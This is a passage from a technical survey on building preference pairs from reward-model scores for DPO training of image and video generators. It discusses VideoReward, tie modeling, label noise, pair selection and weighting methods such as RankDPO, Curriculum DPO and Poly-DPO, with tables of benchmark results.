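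These figures suggest that the labels will contain little information about the order of events, although they are not error rates for real pairs, because generators rarely produce clips with shuffled segments. Li and colleagues trained two reward models on 160,000 pairs made in the same way, which reached 84.9% and 89.5% on shuffled clips. The test used new prompts but the same kinds of damage, so it does not show that the models can judge motion more generally.

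### How VideoReward works

VideoReward is a good example of a video reward model because Liu and colleagues tested its design choices one at a time. They built its 182,000 training pairs from clips of three to six seconds, with the two clips in each pair coming from different generators. The same annotators compared the clips in each pair, with ties allowed, and rated each clip from 1 to 5.

Training the reward model on comparisons worked better than training it on ratings. Two clips can both deserve a rating of 4 even when one is visibly better, and only a comparison records that difference.

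The second concerns ties. The ordinary Bradley-Terry model has no place for them, so training leaves them out and nothing stops the reward model from giving two equally good clips very different scores. Liu and colleagues used a version with a third outcome:

P(A beats B) = exp(r_A) / (exp(r_A) + θ · exp(r_B))

The chance that B wins has the same form with A and B swapped, and the rest is the chance of a tie. With θ = 1 there are no ties and this is the ordinary model. Liu and colleagues set θ to 5, which gives these probabilities:

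| Reward of A minus reward of B | A wins | Tie | B wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.17 | 0.67 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.08 | 0.004 |

(The formula printed in their paper has θ on the wrong term for A, which would keep A's chance of winning below 20% however good it was.)

A tie is most likely when the two rewards are equal, so training on a tied pair pulls its rewards together. On held-out pairs, the reward differences for ties clustered near zero, while those for clear wins stayed large. A pair with a difference near zero is therefore probably a tie, and a developer can leave it out. Modeling ties also changes how to calculate soft labels. A reward difference of 2 means a 0.96 chance of winning if there is no tie, compared with 0.88 in the ordinary model without ties.

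The third finding is about where in the input a reward model takes its scores. Many reward models take all their scores from the last position, after both the video and the prompt, so the same video can get a different visual score with a different prompt. VideoReward puts special tokens for visual and motion quality between the video and the prompt. The underlying language model processes its input from left to right, so these two scores cannot depend on the prompt. The token for text alignment comes after the prompt. Both clips in a DPO pair have the same prompt, so part of this problem would cancel anyway. But a clip could still get a higher visual score for matching the text, which would count text alignment twice.

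The table shows the effect of each change on accuracy, the share of pairs where the reward model and the annotators prefer the same clip, leaving out ties:

| Version | Overall (%) | Visual quality (%) | Motion quality (%) | Text alignment (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained on ratings | 70.16 | 73.61 | 65.56 | 70.95 |
| Trained on comparisons | 72.58 | 77.10 | 73.50 | 71.62 |
| Ties added | 73.39 | 76.31 | 72.40 | 72.12 |
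| Separate tokens added | 73.59 | 75.66 | 74.70 | 72.20 |

Comparisons made the biggest difference, mostly in motion quality, and the other two changes barely affected these figures. Accounting for ties helped more when the benchmark included tied pairs, raising accuracy from 52.33% to 60.52% on visual quality and from 59.43% to 64.64% on motion quality.

### Accuracy on older and newer videos

Liu and colleagues tested VideoReward on two sets of human comparisons. GenAI-Bench has clips of about two seconds, mostly from early generators. They built the other, VideoGen-RewardBench, from four- to six-second clips by 12 newer generators, with 26,500 pairs. Li and colleagues later ran both benchmarks again with newer reward models. All figures leave out ties:

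| Scorer | Older videos, Liu (%) | Newer videos, Liu (%) | Older videos, Li (%) | Newer videos, Li (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VideoScore | 71.69 | 50.22 | 70.4 | 61.1 |
| LiFT | 58.39 | 57.26 | 50.7 | 56.8 |
| VisionReward | 72.41 | 67.59 | 73.8 | 69.0 |
| VideoReward | 72.89 | 73.59 | 69.9 | 73.2 |
| PickScore | – | – | 74.1 | 62.6 |
| VideoScore2 | – | – | 68.5 | 67.7 |
| UnifiedReward-2.0 | – | – | 80.5 | 77.5 |

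VideoScore did about as well as the others on older videos and no better than chance on newer ones. Its developers had trained it mostly on short, low-resolution clips from early generators, whose typical faults are much rarer now. The drop is smaller in the later test, but still 9 points. VideoReward looks steadier, although Liu and colleagues used only its text alignment score on the older videos, because those clips looked so different from its training data. A good benchmark result is therefore weak evidence of how well a reward model will judge outputs from a generator that came out after the benchmark.

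Image reward models have the same problem. *HPSv3++* (2026) tested HPSv3 on images from Qwen-Image, a newer generator, and found that HPSv3 agreed with people on prompt-following in 73.3% of pairs. HPSv3++, an extension trained on comparisons of Qwen-Image outputs, reached 88.1%. Both figures are probably somewhat high because the developers removed pairs where HPSv3 and a second automatic judge both disagreed with the human label, which excluded some of HPSv3's mistakes from the test.

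UnifiedReward-2.0 has the best result on newer videos, but a reward model can do well on this benchmark by recognizing which generator made a clip. Li and colleagues predicted the winner of each pair without watching the videos, by choosing whichever generator had won more often against the other in the rest of the data. This was right 77.4% of the time, more often than VideoReward and almost as often as UnifiedReward-2.0. Both clips in a DPO pair usually come from the same generator, so recognizing the generator does not help there, and accuracy may be lower than the benchmark suggests. For the same reason, every pair in the HPSv3++ data comes from one generator.

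Benchmark accuracy is also a poor guide to which reward model will train the better generator. One of Li and colleagues' reward models scored below VideoReward on three of four benchmarks, but people preferred the generator trained with Li's model in 56.2% of 240 comparisons. Tang and colleagues trained the video generator Wan 2.2 for visual quality. Its text agreement score fell from 0.428 to 0.392 when they used VideoReward. The score rose to 0.446 when they used RewardVerse, although RewardVerse is less accurate on VideoGen-RewardBench. Both experiments used GRPO instead of DPO, and both teams were testing their own reward model.

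### How many labels would be wrong

A reward model with 73.59% accuracy mislabels 26.41% of the benchmark's pairs. If a developer's pairs were equally hard, about 2,640 out of 10,000 would train the generator toward the worse output.

At the start of training every pair has the same weight, so the 2,640 wrong labels cancel 2,640 of the right ones, leaving about 4,720 right labels to train the generator. Later the wrong labels count for more. If the generator has learned to give the better output a margin of 2, a correctly labeled pair has a weight of 0.12, while a mislabeled pair has a margin of −2 and a weight of 0.88. If nothing distinguishes the wrong labels from the right ones, their effects balance at a margin of about 1.0, where the better output's predicted chance of winning is 0.74. Beyond that point, the generator mostly memorizes individual pairs.

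Pairs with a large score gap should have fewer wrong labels, because a small error in the scores can reverse a close result but not a clear one. A simple model gives an idea of the size of the effect. Assume that the score gap is the true quality difference plus a random error, both with normal distributions, and that overall accuracy is 73.59%. The share of wrong labels then depends on the gap as follows:

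| Score gap, in standard deviations of all gaps | Wrong labels (%) |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 41 |
| 1 | 18 |
| 2 | 3 |

In IsoVRBench, Li and colleagues made worse versions of clips by cutting the number of denoising steps from 50 to either 16 or 8. Eight of the nine reward models were 7.4 to 14.2 points more accurate when the worse version used 8 steps, which made the quality difference larger.

The calculation assumes that the reward model's errors are random, but many are systematic. If a reward model scores warm lighting higher, the pairs with the largest score gaps may be those that differ most in lighting. Selecting for large gaps would then concentrate this bias in the training data instead of removing the reward model's errors.

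### Testing a reward model on one's own generator

Measuring how accurate the reward model's labels will be requires comparing some of them with human judgments. A few hundred pairs are enough for a rough estimate. The pairs should come from the generator that will be trained, using the kind of prompts it will be trained on.

One way to test the reward model against human judgment is to sort candidate pairs by score gap and take 100 pairs each from the smallest, middle and largest thirds. Two people judge every pair without seeing the scores, and a third settles disagreements. The two outputs appear in random order, and ties are allowed. Including a few pairs of identical clips can help check that raters are paying attention. Li and colleagues used 64 such pairs, and their raters marked every one as a tie.

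The results might look like this (the numbers are invented):

| Score gap | Pairs with a human preference | Reward model agrees | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small | 70 | 41 | 59 |
| Medium | 84 | 62 | 74 |
| Large | 93 | 82 | 88 |

Here it would make sense to train on the pairs with large gaps, where about 12% of labels are wrong. That group has only 93 pairs, so its true accuracy could be anywhere from about 82% to 95%. If accuracy were the same in all three groups, selecting pairs by gap size would not reduce the share of wrong labels.

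The same data can set the scale for soft labels. An accuracy of 88% corresponds to a Bradley-Terry difference of 2, so if the average gap in the large group is 0.5, dividing all gaps by 0.25 gives roughly the right probabilities.

The pairs that the reward model got wrong are worth checking for a consistent bias, such as choosing the brighter clip in ten of the eleven large-gap mistakes. However, 100% accuracy is not a realistic target. When Li and colleagues had people compare clips from similar generators three times, the answers from any two rounds matched on only 59.4% of the comparisons.

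Two quick checks need no human labels. The first is to shuffle segments of one's own high-motion clips and see whether the reward model scores the shuffled versions lower. The second is to measure how much scores vary between outputs for the same prompt. For HPSv3, the standard deviation was 3.53 on images from Stable Diffusion 1.5, an old generator in its training data, and 2.79 on images from Qwen-Image, which was not in that data. An unusually small spread can therefore be a sign that the outputs are unlike anything in the training data. The second check does not work for HPSv3++, because part of its training directly rewards a larger spread.

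A reward model that passes these tests may fail them later, since training changes the generator's outputs.

### Combining several scores

DPO needs a single winner in each pair, but a reward model may return several scores, and a developer may want to use more than one model. The most common solution is a weighted sum of the scores. *WorldReasonBench* (2026), a benchmark of reasoning in generated videos, turns human ratings into preference pairs this way, with weights of 0.4 for reasoning and 0.3 each for consistency over time and visual appeal.

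The scores have to be on the same scale before they are added. If one score typically varies by 2 points between outputs and another by 0.1, the second has almost no effect on the sum. Liu and colleagues normalize VideoReward's three scores on a validation set before averaging them. It is better to use one constant per score for the whole dataset, because normalizing within each prompt, as GRPO does, would turn tiny differences into large ones.

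The weights matter a good deal, because a quality with no weight can get worse. Liu and colleagues tried different weights when they guided generation directly with their reward model for noisy video. With all the weight on text alignment, the guided clips beat the ordinary ones on text alignment 70% of the time and on motion quality 46% of the time. With the weight split between visual and motion quality, they won on motion quality 93% of the time but on text alignment only 27%.

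Even with equal weights, the winner on the sum may be worse on one of the parts. How often this happens depends on how closely the scores are correlated. For three normally distributed scores with equal weights:

| Correlation between any two scores | Winner on the sum also leads on a given score (%) | Pairs where one output leads on all three (%) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 70 | 25 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 50 |

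For example, if the scores are uncorrelated, 30% of pairs train the generator toward worse text alignment and cancel out much of the benefit from the other 70%.

VisionReward avoids this by requiring the winner to be better on every dimension. This rule discards many pairs, as the last column shows. With three uncorrelated scores, only a quarter of pairs qualify, and with five, only one in sixteen would. Generating more outputs per prompt helps, since four clips make six pairs, of which 1.5 would qualify on average with three uncorrelated scores. But the rule also discards pairs where one clip is far better on two scores and very slightly worse on the third, a difference that may be noise. A reasonable compromise is to choose the winner by the sum of the scores and reject the pair if the winner is clearly worse on any single score.

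For some faults, canceling the reward of images that have them works better than adding a bonus for images that don't. Ban and colleagues found that training FLUX.2 on human preferences led to garbled text and a drift toward photorealism, even when the prompt asked for another style. They built detectors for both faults and tried two ways of using them. When images without the fault earned extra reward, the trained generator beat the original in 52.6% of comparisons. When the detector only canceled the preference reward of images with the fault, it won 63.5%. With PickScore as the preference model, the figures were 41.9% and 57.1%. These results come from single training runs with online reinforcement learning, but the same idea is easy to use for DPO by allowing an output with a detected fault only as the loser in a preference pair.

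Some criteria apply only to certain prompts. Ban and colleagues also penalized image content not mentioned in the prompt. This makes sense for "a plain white mug on a white background", but a painting of a country road may well include flowers even if the prompt doesn't mention them. Applying the penalty only to prompts that needed to be followed strictly raised the win rate from 60.5% to 64.2%.

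## Sampling candidates and turning scores into pairs

Turning reward-model scores into training pairs requires deciding which prompts to use, which generator makes the candidates, how many candidates to sample per prompt, which pairs to keep and how much to weight each pair in the loss.

### Prompts

For *VideoDPO*, Liu and colleagues drew their 10,000 prompts from VidProM, a collection of text-to-video prompts written by people. Training on a quarter of the prompts did not improve the generator's VBench total, which was 80.44 before training and 80.21 after. Training on half of them raised the total to 80.83, and training on all of them raised it to 81.93.

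Real users' prompts resemble those the generator will later receive, but many are badly written. *Automated Filtering of Human Feedback Data for Aligning Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (Yang, Kim and colleagues, 2024) reports typos, duplicates, and sexual or violent content in Pick-a-Pic v2, which has about 850,000 human comparisons for 59,000 prompts. Training on the full dataset raised the harmfulness of generated images by at least 30%, even for neutral prompts such as "a woman standing".

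The filtering method FiFA has a language model rate each prompt from 0 to 10 for clarity, suitable difficulty and absence of harmful content. Prompts in Pick-a-Pic v2 averaged 6.81, but those in the pairs with the largest reward score gaps averaged 5.71 and were less varied. A developer who selects pairs purely by reward score gap may therefore end up with worse prompts without noticing.

Another approach balances the prompts by subject. In *ViPO*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2026) collected one million image pairs, with 200,000 each for aesthetics, agreement with the prompt, rendering of written words, portraits and composition. They argue that random collection fills a dataset with simple cases and leaves too few difficult ones.

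### The generator that makes the candidates

The obvious source of candidates is the generator that will be trained, since its own outputs contain the faults that training should remove. But it can supply a good winner only if some of its outputs are good. Liu and colleagues list this dependence among the limitations of *VideoDPO*.

Suppose a generator draws the requested number of objects in 10% of its outputs. If it samples four candidates per prompt, at least one will have the correct count for 34% of prompts. Sampling 16 candidates raises this to 81%. For the remaining prompts, every candidate has the wrong count, so the pair can only train some other quality.

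The alternative is to take candidates from other generators. Karthik, Coskun and colleagues (2024) did this in *Scalable Ranked Preference Optimization for Text-to-Image Generation* to build a dataset called Syn-Pic. They ran 58,000 prompts from Pick-a-Pic v2 through SDXL, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, PixArt-Σ and Stable Cascade, then used five reward models to compare the four images for each prompt. Generating and labeling the images took ten days of A100 time. They estimated the cost at about $200, compared with roughly $50,000 for Pick-a-Pic v2.

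They then trained SDXL on several versions of the data. RankDPO is their own loss, which uses the full ranking of the four images. For prompt-following, a visual question-answering model checks the details of the prompt, and for visual quality a multimodal language model rates the image:

| Images and labels | Loss | Prompt-following | Visual quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No preference training | – | 74.65 | 0.72 |
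| Four generators, random labels | DPO | 75.66 | 0.74 |
| Pick-a-Pic v2, human labels | DPO | 76.74 | 0.74 |
| Four generators, one reward model | DPO | 78.04 | 0.83 |
| Four generators, five reward models | DPO | 78.84 | 0.81 |
| SDXL only, reward-model labels | RankDPO | 78.40 | 0.74 |
| Four generators, five reward models | RankDPO | 79.26 | 0.81 |

The random labels are a control because they cancel out on average and should not improve the model. Prompt-following still rose by a point with them, so differences of about a point in this table may be noise.

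Training SDXL on its own images gave most of the improvement in prompt-following. It improved visual quality no more than training with random labels did, while using images from four generators clearly raised the visual quality score. Part of that gain probably comes from imitation, because some of the winning images come from generators that are better than SDXL. If the reward model scores one generator's style highest, SDXL may learn to copy that style without gaining the generator's ability.

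The images in Pick-a-Pic v2 came from older generators and have half the width and height, so the datasets being compared differ in both their images and their labels. The table therefore does not show that reward models label better than people.

### How many candidates per prompt

Sampling more candidates for a prompt tends to raise the highest score and lower the lowest. If the scores follow a normal distribution, the expected gap between the two depends only on the number of candidates and the standard deviation.

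The table adds an estimate of how many labels would be wrong. It uses the same simple model as before, in which the reward model's errors are random and it ranks 73.59% of randomly chosen pairs correctly. The last column shows how many prompts a budget of 40,000 clips would cover:

| Candidates per prompt | Expected gap, in standard deviations | Wrong labels (%) | Prompts covered |
|---|---|---|---|
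| 2 | 1.13 | 26 | 20,000 |
| 4 | 2.06 | 12 | 10,000 |
| 8 | 2.85 | 5 | 5,000 |
| 16 | 3.53 | 2 | 2,500 |

Going from two to four candidates per prompt widens the expected gap between the highest and lowest scores by 0.93 standard deviations and more than halves the share of wrong labels. Going from eight to 16 widens the gap by only 0.68 and requires eight extra clips per prompt instead of two. On a fixed budget, each doubling halves the number of prompts, and *VideoDPO*'s results with fewer prompts suggest that this hurts performance. Four candidates is a sensible starting point for video. Generating images takes much less compute, so eight or more may be worthwhile.

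The estimate of wrong labels is too low for large groups, because a consistent bias in the reward model is more likely to determine the winner among 16 candidates than among four.

### OmniScore, the scorer in *VideoDPO*

Liu and colleagues scored their clips with OmniScore, a weighted sum of seven measurements:

| Measurement | How the program makes it | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Motion smoothness | A frame-interpolation model judges whether the movement is plausible | 4 |
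| Flicker | Average difference between frames in static parts | 4 |
| Subject consistency | Similarity of image features across frames | 4 |
| Imaging quality | A predictor of blur, noise and overexposure | 4 |
| Aesthetic quality | A predictor trained on people's ratings | 4 |
| Amount of motion | Optical flow, which estimates how far things move between frames | 4 |
| Agreement with the prompt | A model that matches video with text | 1 |

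Four of the raw measurements have narrow or unusual ranges, so the program first rescales them to run from 0 to 1. For subject consistency, it maps 0.1462 to 0 and 1.0 to 1, which turns a raw value of 0.95 into 0.94.

The six visual measurements together have 24 times the weight of agreement with the prompt. If one clip is 0.1 better on aesthetic quality and another is 0.3 better on agreement with the prompt, the first clip scores higher by 4 × 0.1 − 1 × 0.3 = 0.1. Training improved agreement with the prompt more than visual quality, even though the weights favor visual quality. VBench's score for agreement with the prompt rose from 73.42 to 77.38, while its visual quality score rose from 82.20 to 83.07.

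One possible reason is that some of the visual measurements hardly differ among four clips generated from the same prompt, so their large weights have little effect.

Using several measurements helped. Training on agreement with the prompt alone gave a VBench total of 80.20, aesthetic quality alone 79.65, and subject consistency alone 77.05, all below the untrained generator's 80.44.

VBench is a favorable test here because OmniScore uses models taken from it. PickScore did not change, and HPS rose from 0.258 to 0.261. In the supplement to the published paper, Liu and colleagues found that OmniScore agreed with 78% of a set of human preference labels. They also showed ten people clips from four versions of the generator for 20 prompts. The participants chose the *VideoDPO* version's clips 46% of the time, the VADER version's 24%, the supervised fine-tuning version's 16% and the original's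 14%. The study was small, but *VideoDPO*'s lead was large. The generator produced less motion after training, even though OmniScore rewards motion.

### Which pairs to keep

Four clips make six possible pairs. Liu and colleagues compared four ways of choosing among them:

| Pairs used for each prompt | Number | VBench total | Visual quality | Agreement with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Every clip against every lower-scoring clip | 6 | 81.32 | 83.46 | 72.74 |
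| Best clip against each of the others | 3 | 80.80 | 82.74 | 73.03 |
| Each of the others against the worst clip | 3 | 80.73 | 82.40 | 74.08 |
| Best clip against worst clip | 1 | 81.93 | 83.07 | 77.38 |

Pairing the best sample with the worst gave the highest total score, but its lead came entirely from agreement with the prompt. Using all six pairs per prompt gave better visual quality. The runs may also differ in how much of their data they used, since 3,000 steps with a batch size of eight cover only 24,000 pairs, while six pairs for each of 10,000 prompts make 60,000.

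#### Filtering by score gap

The best and worst of four clips can have nearly the same score, and pairs with small gaps are more often labeled wrong. Even so, dropping these pairs made the result worse in *VideoDPO*. The total score fell to 81.42 when Liu and colleagues dropped the 25% of pairs with the smallest gaps, to 81.29 when they dropped 50%, and to 80.08 when they dropped 75%.

They suggest that the filter removed too many prompts, as each prompt had only one pair. Their experiments with fewer prompts make it possible to check this, by comparing datasets of the same size:

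| Share of the data used | Pairs with the largest score gaps | Reduced set of prompts, no filter |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 80.08 | 80.21 |
| 50% | 81.29 | 80.83 |
| 100% | 81.93 | 81.93 |

With the dataset cut to half its size, pairs with large score gaps did somewhat better than an unfiltered set of the same size. At a quarter of the size, they did no better. So the drop in performance seems to come mainly from having less data, and small-gap pairs are almost as useful as the others.

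FiFA gave the opposite result. Yang and colleagues give every pair an importance score:

importance = score gap + 0.5 · prompt rating + 0.5 · log(distance to neighboring prompts)

The distance measures how different a prompt is from the most similar prompts in the collection, so it is larger for unusual prompts. Two extra points of prompt rating add as much to a pair's importance as one extra point of score gap. FiFA keeps the pairs with the highest importance, normally with a limit of five per prompt.

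One study kept 5,000 of the 850,000 pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2. Stable Diffusion 1.5 had a PickScore of 20.82 before training, 21.19 after training on all the pairs and 21.64 after training on the 5,000. For SDXL, the two trained models had nearly equal PickScores, at 22.73 and 22.76, but people preferred the model trained on less data by 54.8% to 37.0%. That model took 18 GPU-hours to train, compared with 1,760 for the other.

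The filtered runs also used a higher learning rate and smaller batches, so the filter may not explain all of the improvement. In a fairer test that changed only how pairs were selected, removing the score gap from the importance score clearly worsened the results, and choosing the pairs with the smallest gaps gave the worst result.

The two findings are compatible because their datasets differ. Pick-a-Pic v2 has about 14 pairs per prompt, most with small score gaps, and its human labels may be close to random. *VideoDPO* had only one pair per prompt, already made from the highest- and lowest-scoring candidates. Filtering helps when data is plentiful and much of it is nearly uninformative. With one pair per prompt, generating a few more candidates for the prompts with small gaps is better than discarding those prompts.

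FiFA needs a change when the labels come from people, because it ignores the sign of the score gap. It therefore also treats a pair as important when the reward model scores the sample people rejected much higher than the one they preferred. This can't happen when the same reward model supplies the labels.

#### Ties

If scores are normally distributed, the gap between the highest and lowest is below half a standard deviation for about 28% of prompts with two candidates and less than 2% with four. Sampling more candidates therefore removes most near-ties. The rest come from prompts where all candidates are about equally good, or from scorers with a coarse scale.

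When two outputs tie, a hard label trains the generator toward an arbitrary choice. Dropping the pair avoids this. A soft label of 0.5 keeps the pair and trains the generator to leave the relative probability of the two outputs unchanged, which may help prevent drift. The soft label makes sense if the outputs are equally good, but not if the scorer fails to detect a difference between them.

### Weighting pairs by how rare their scores are

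*VideoDPO* keeps all its pairs but gives some more weight. Liu and colleagues sort the scores of all 40,000 clips into bins of width 0.01 and record the share of clips in each bin. The frequency of a pair is the geometric mean of the frequencies of its two scores, and its weight is

w = (peak frequency / pair frequency)^a

where the peak frequency belongs to the fullest bin. The DPO loss for the pair is multiplied by w. If 4% of clips score about the same as the winner and 1% about the same as the loser, the pair frequency is √(0.04 × 0.01) = 0.02. With a peak frequency of 0.1 and an exponent of 1, the weight is 5. An exponent of 0 gives every pair a weight of 1, and an exponent of 2 would raise this pair's weight to 25.

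The weight depends on how rare the two scores are rather than on the gap between them, although it is meant to emphasize pairs with a clear difference. Two very poor clips whose scores each have a frequency of 0.01 form a pair with a weight of 10, even if the scores are only 0.02 apart. A pair with one score on each side of the distribution's peak, both with a frequency of 0.05, gets a weight of 2, although its gap may be much larger. Junghye Kim, who had read the paper and its code, raised this question on GitHub. Choosing the best and worst clips makes such cases less common but doesn't rule them out. The frequencies also cover all prompts together, so a prompt with unusual scores for any reason gets a high weight.

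The reported gain from weighting is hard to trust. The first version of the paper, from December 2024, has these VBench results in two different tables:

| Exponent, with four clips per prompt | Clips per prompt | VBench total | Visual quality | Agreement with the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 80.89 | 82.78 | 73.32 |
| 0.5 | 3 | 81.51 | 82.99 | 75.60 |
| 1 | 4 | 81.93 | 83.07 | 77.38 |

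The last row should match because it describes the same model in both tables. The other two rows describe different experiments and have different PickScores, yet their six VBench numbers match to two decimal places, which is unlikely to happen by chance. Most likely somebody copied one set of VBench results into the wrong table, in which case the evidence for either weighting or more candidates is missing. An exponent of 2 also reached 81.93, with better agreement with the prompt but lower visual quality.

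The same version gives two values for the exponent, 0.72 in the description of the setup and 1 in the table of results. Kim noticed that the code seems to use 0.72 for the peak frequency, so the paper may have swapped the two constants. A swap would have a limited effect, because the peak frequency multiplies every weight by the same amount, and AdamW, the optimizer in these experiments, largely cancels a constant factor in the loss.

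Liu and colleagues published the paper at the CVPR conference in June 2025. Its supplement has the same OmniScore weights and the same total of 81.93. Anyone who wants to use the weighting should test it against plain DPO on their own data, which takes only one extra training run.

### Weighting pairs by rank and estimated quality

RankDPO keeps all the pairs from a group and weights them by an estimate of how much better one image is than the other. Karthik and colleagues estimate an image's quality, φ, as the share of its comparisons that it wins. With four images and five reward models, each image has 15 comparisons. The weight for images i and j is

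w = |2^φᵢ − 2^φⱼ| · |1/log(1 + rankᵢ) − 1/log(1 + rankⱼ)|

The first factor grows with the difference in quality. The second comes from research on search engines, where the order of the top results matters more than the order further down. Suppose the four images win 13, 9, 6 and 2 of their comparisons. With logarithms to base 2, the weights are:

| Pair | Weight | Share of total (%) |
|---|---|---|
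| 1st and 4th | 0.414 | 46 |
| 1st and 3rd | 0.252 | 28 |
| 1st and 2nd | 0.114 | 13 |
| 2nd and 4th | 0.084 | 9 |
| 2nd and 3rd | 0.026 | 3 |
| 3rd and 4th | 0.015 | 2 |

RankDPO puts nearly half the weight on the pair made up of the best and worst images, and 86% on pairs that include the best image. It is therefore closer to the rule in *VideoDPO* than you might expect from its use of the full ranking.

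The win share is a convenient estimate because it needs no common scale. PickScore and ImageReward produce very different numbers, but the scores from either model can be used to rank two images. But a narrow win counts as much as a clear one, so φ measures agreement among the reward models more than the size of the score differences.

On SDXL, ordinary DPO with labels from the five reward models raised the prompt-following score from 74.65 to 78.84. Weighting by the difference in quality raised it to 79.15, and adding the ranks raised it to 79.26. These last two gains are much smaller than the one-point change that random labels produced. The evidence for weighting is stronger on another measure of prompt-following, where it raised the score from 86.27 to 87.43, but the ranks again added little (0.09).

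The whole procedure raised SDXL's accuracy on GenEval from 0.55 to 0.61. It also raised Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's accuracy from 0.70 to 0.74, even though that model's developers had already trained it with DPO on three million human preferences. Most of the improvement seems to come from the images and labels.

### Easy pairs before hard ones

Curriculum learning starts training with easy examples and adds harder ones later. *Curriculum Direct Preference Optimization for Diffusion and Consistency Models* (Croitoru, Hondru and colleagues, 2024) applies it to DPO, treating a pair as easy if the reward model ranks its two samples far apart and hard if it ranks them close together.

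Curriculum DPO divides the pairs into five groups by the difference in rank between the two images. With 500 images for a prompt, the first group has pairs at least 400 places apart, the second has pairs 300 to 399 places apart, and so on. Training begins with the first group and adds the next after every 400 steps. A minimum gap excludes pairs whose images are too close to rank reliably. In their experiments, Croitoru and colleagues formed the groups from differences in score instead of rank, because the scores were unevenly distributed.

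All five groups are in use after 1,600 of the 10,000 steps, so the ordering affects only the first 16% of training. From then on, most pairs are hard. In the rank-based version, the easiest group contains only 4% of the possible pairs.

They trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with one reward model for agreement with the text and another for aesthetics. Nine people also rated the images from 1 to 5:

| Method | Text score | People's text rating | Aesthetic score | People's aesthetic rating |
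|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.680 | 2.28 | 5.52 | 3.51 |
| DPO with random order | 0.761 | 2.82 | 5.71 | 2.91 |
| Curriculum DPO | 0.770 | 3.18 | 5.82 | 3.66 |

On simple prompts about animals, Curriculum DPO scored best on every measure, and it also beat DDPO, the policy-gradient method, on every reward score tested. With 50 images per prompt, it roughly matched DPO's results with 500.

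In the aesthetics columns, ordinary DPO's aesthetic score rose while people's rating fell by 0.6, so the generator had learned to raise the predictor's score in a way that people disliked. Curriculum DPO avoided this here, possibly because the minimum gap excluded pairs whose ranking depended on the predictor's quirks. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of the minimum gap from that of the training order, but a run with the same minimum gap and a random order would.

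The tests also used very few prompts. One training set had 135, such as "a dog riding a bike", and judging by its size, the test set appears to contain 50 new images for each of the same prompts. The results may therefore be weak evidence of how the method performs on new prompts. Still, sorting pairs by score gap takes almost no compute, so the method is easy to try.

### Pairs whose criteria conflict

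One image in a pair can look better but follow the prompt less closely. To measure how often scores conflict, Li and colleagues scored the pairs in Pick-a-Pic v2 with PickScore, ImageReward, HPSv2, an aesthetic predictor and CLIP. All five gave the same image the higher score in only 20.79% of pairs. The scores are still correlated, since five unrelated scorers would agree by chance in 6.25% of pairs.

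#### Changing the loss

Their method, Poly-DPO, adds one term to the DPO loss. If p is the probability that the generator in training currently gives to the labeled winner, the loss is

L = −log p + α · (1 − p)

This multiplies the usual gradient weight, 1 − p, by 1 + αp. A positive α therefore shifts attention away from pairs that the generator ranks contrary to their labels. The table shows each pair's weight relative to a pair with p = 0.5:

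| Probability given to the winner | DPO | Poly-DPO, α = 8 | Poly-DPO, α = −0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.80 | 0.65 | 2.28 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.15 |

This reduces the influence of wrong labels. Under ordinary DPO, once the generator has learned to give better outputs a margin of 2, a mislabeled pair has 7.4 times the weight of a correctly labeled one. With α = 8, the ratio is 1.8. If 26.41% of labels are wrong at random, the effects of correct and wrong labels cancel out at a margin of about 2.8 instead of 1.0, so the generator can learn more before the errors stop it.

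Li and colleagues found that α = 8 worked best on Pick-a-Pic v2. Stable Diffusion 1.5 scored 42.34 on GenEval before training, 43.00 with Diffusion-DPO and 49.87 with Poly-DPO. For SDXL, the scores were 55.63, 58.02 and 60.34. The Diffusion-DPO figures come from models that other researchers released, so differences in training settings may explain part of the gap. A positive α also enlarges every gradient. When α is 8, gradients are five times as large at the start of training.

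A negative α is meant for pairs in which the winner is too easy to tell from the loser. To test it, Li and colleagues shuffled the losers in a dataset so that each was paired with a winner from a different prompt. With ordinary DPO, the generator quickly became confident and learned to reproduce the winners instead of learning the subtler differences within pairs. A negative α reduced this problem. The same problem could arise when a pair's candidates come from two generators of very different quality.

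#### Changing the data

The ViPO dataset has a separate set of pairs for each quality, to avoid conflicts. Its images come from recent generators such as FLUX and Qwen-Image, and several vision-language models filter and label them. On this data the best α was about zero, which makes Poly-DPO the same as DPO. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that good data makes the extra term unnecessary.

Fine-tuning Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium on the winners raised its GenEval score from 0.69 to 0.80, and then training it on the pairs raised the score to 0.83. Its accuracy in rendering words rose from 0.44 to 0.59 and then to 0.70. For FLUX.1-dev, fine-tuning on winners cut word accuracy from 0.49 to 0.21, but training on pairs raised it to 0.69. Much of the improvement on GenEval came from the winners alone, while the losers mattered most for rendering text.

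*VideoDPO* made 10,000 preference pairs for each of four qualities (agreement with the prompt, aesthetics, smoothness and amount of motion) and trained on all 40,000. The VBench total fell to 78.26, below the generator's score before DPO. The four sets may well have contradicted each other, since a clip that beats another on smoothness can easily lose to it on motion. ViPO chose its prompts and images for each category, which should make direct contradictions rarer. So collecting separate pairs for each quality can work, but labeling the same clips several times by different criteria is risky.

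To check the labels, Li and colleagues had 18 people judge a sample of pairs. The automatic labeler agreed with the majority in 84.0% of image pairs and 71.7% of video pairs. Individual people agreed with the majority in 74.9% of image pairs and 72.2% of video pairs. On motion quality, the labeler's agreement was 55.0%, little better than chance, compared with 67.2% for people.

ViPO also includes video pairs, though the paper gives their number as 300,000 in the text and 30,000 in a table. Training a small version of the video generator Wan2.1 on them improved its scores on eight of the nine VBench-2.0 measures that Li and colleagues list. The score for how materials respond to temperature fell from 72.26 to 68.53.

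### Pairs for a narrower aim

The same procedure can train for one specific quality, such as personalized safety. People differ in what they want an image generator to show. One user may want no blood, while another may need realistic pictures for a history lesson.

When preferences differ between users, the prompt alone doesn't determine which image is better, so the training data also needs a profile of each user. The generator and the scorer must both take this profile as input. The two images in a pair must have the same prompt and profile, because the normalizer Z in the DPO derivation depends on both and cancels only when they match.

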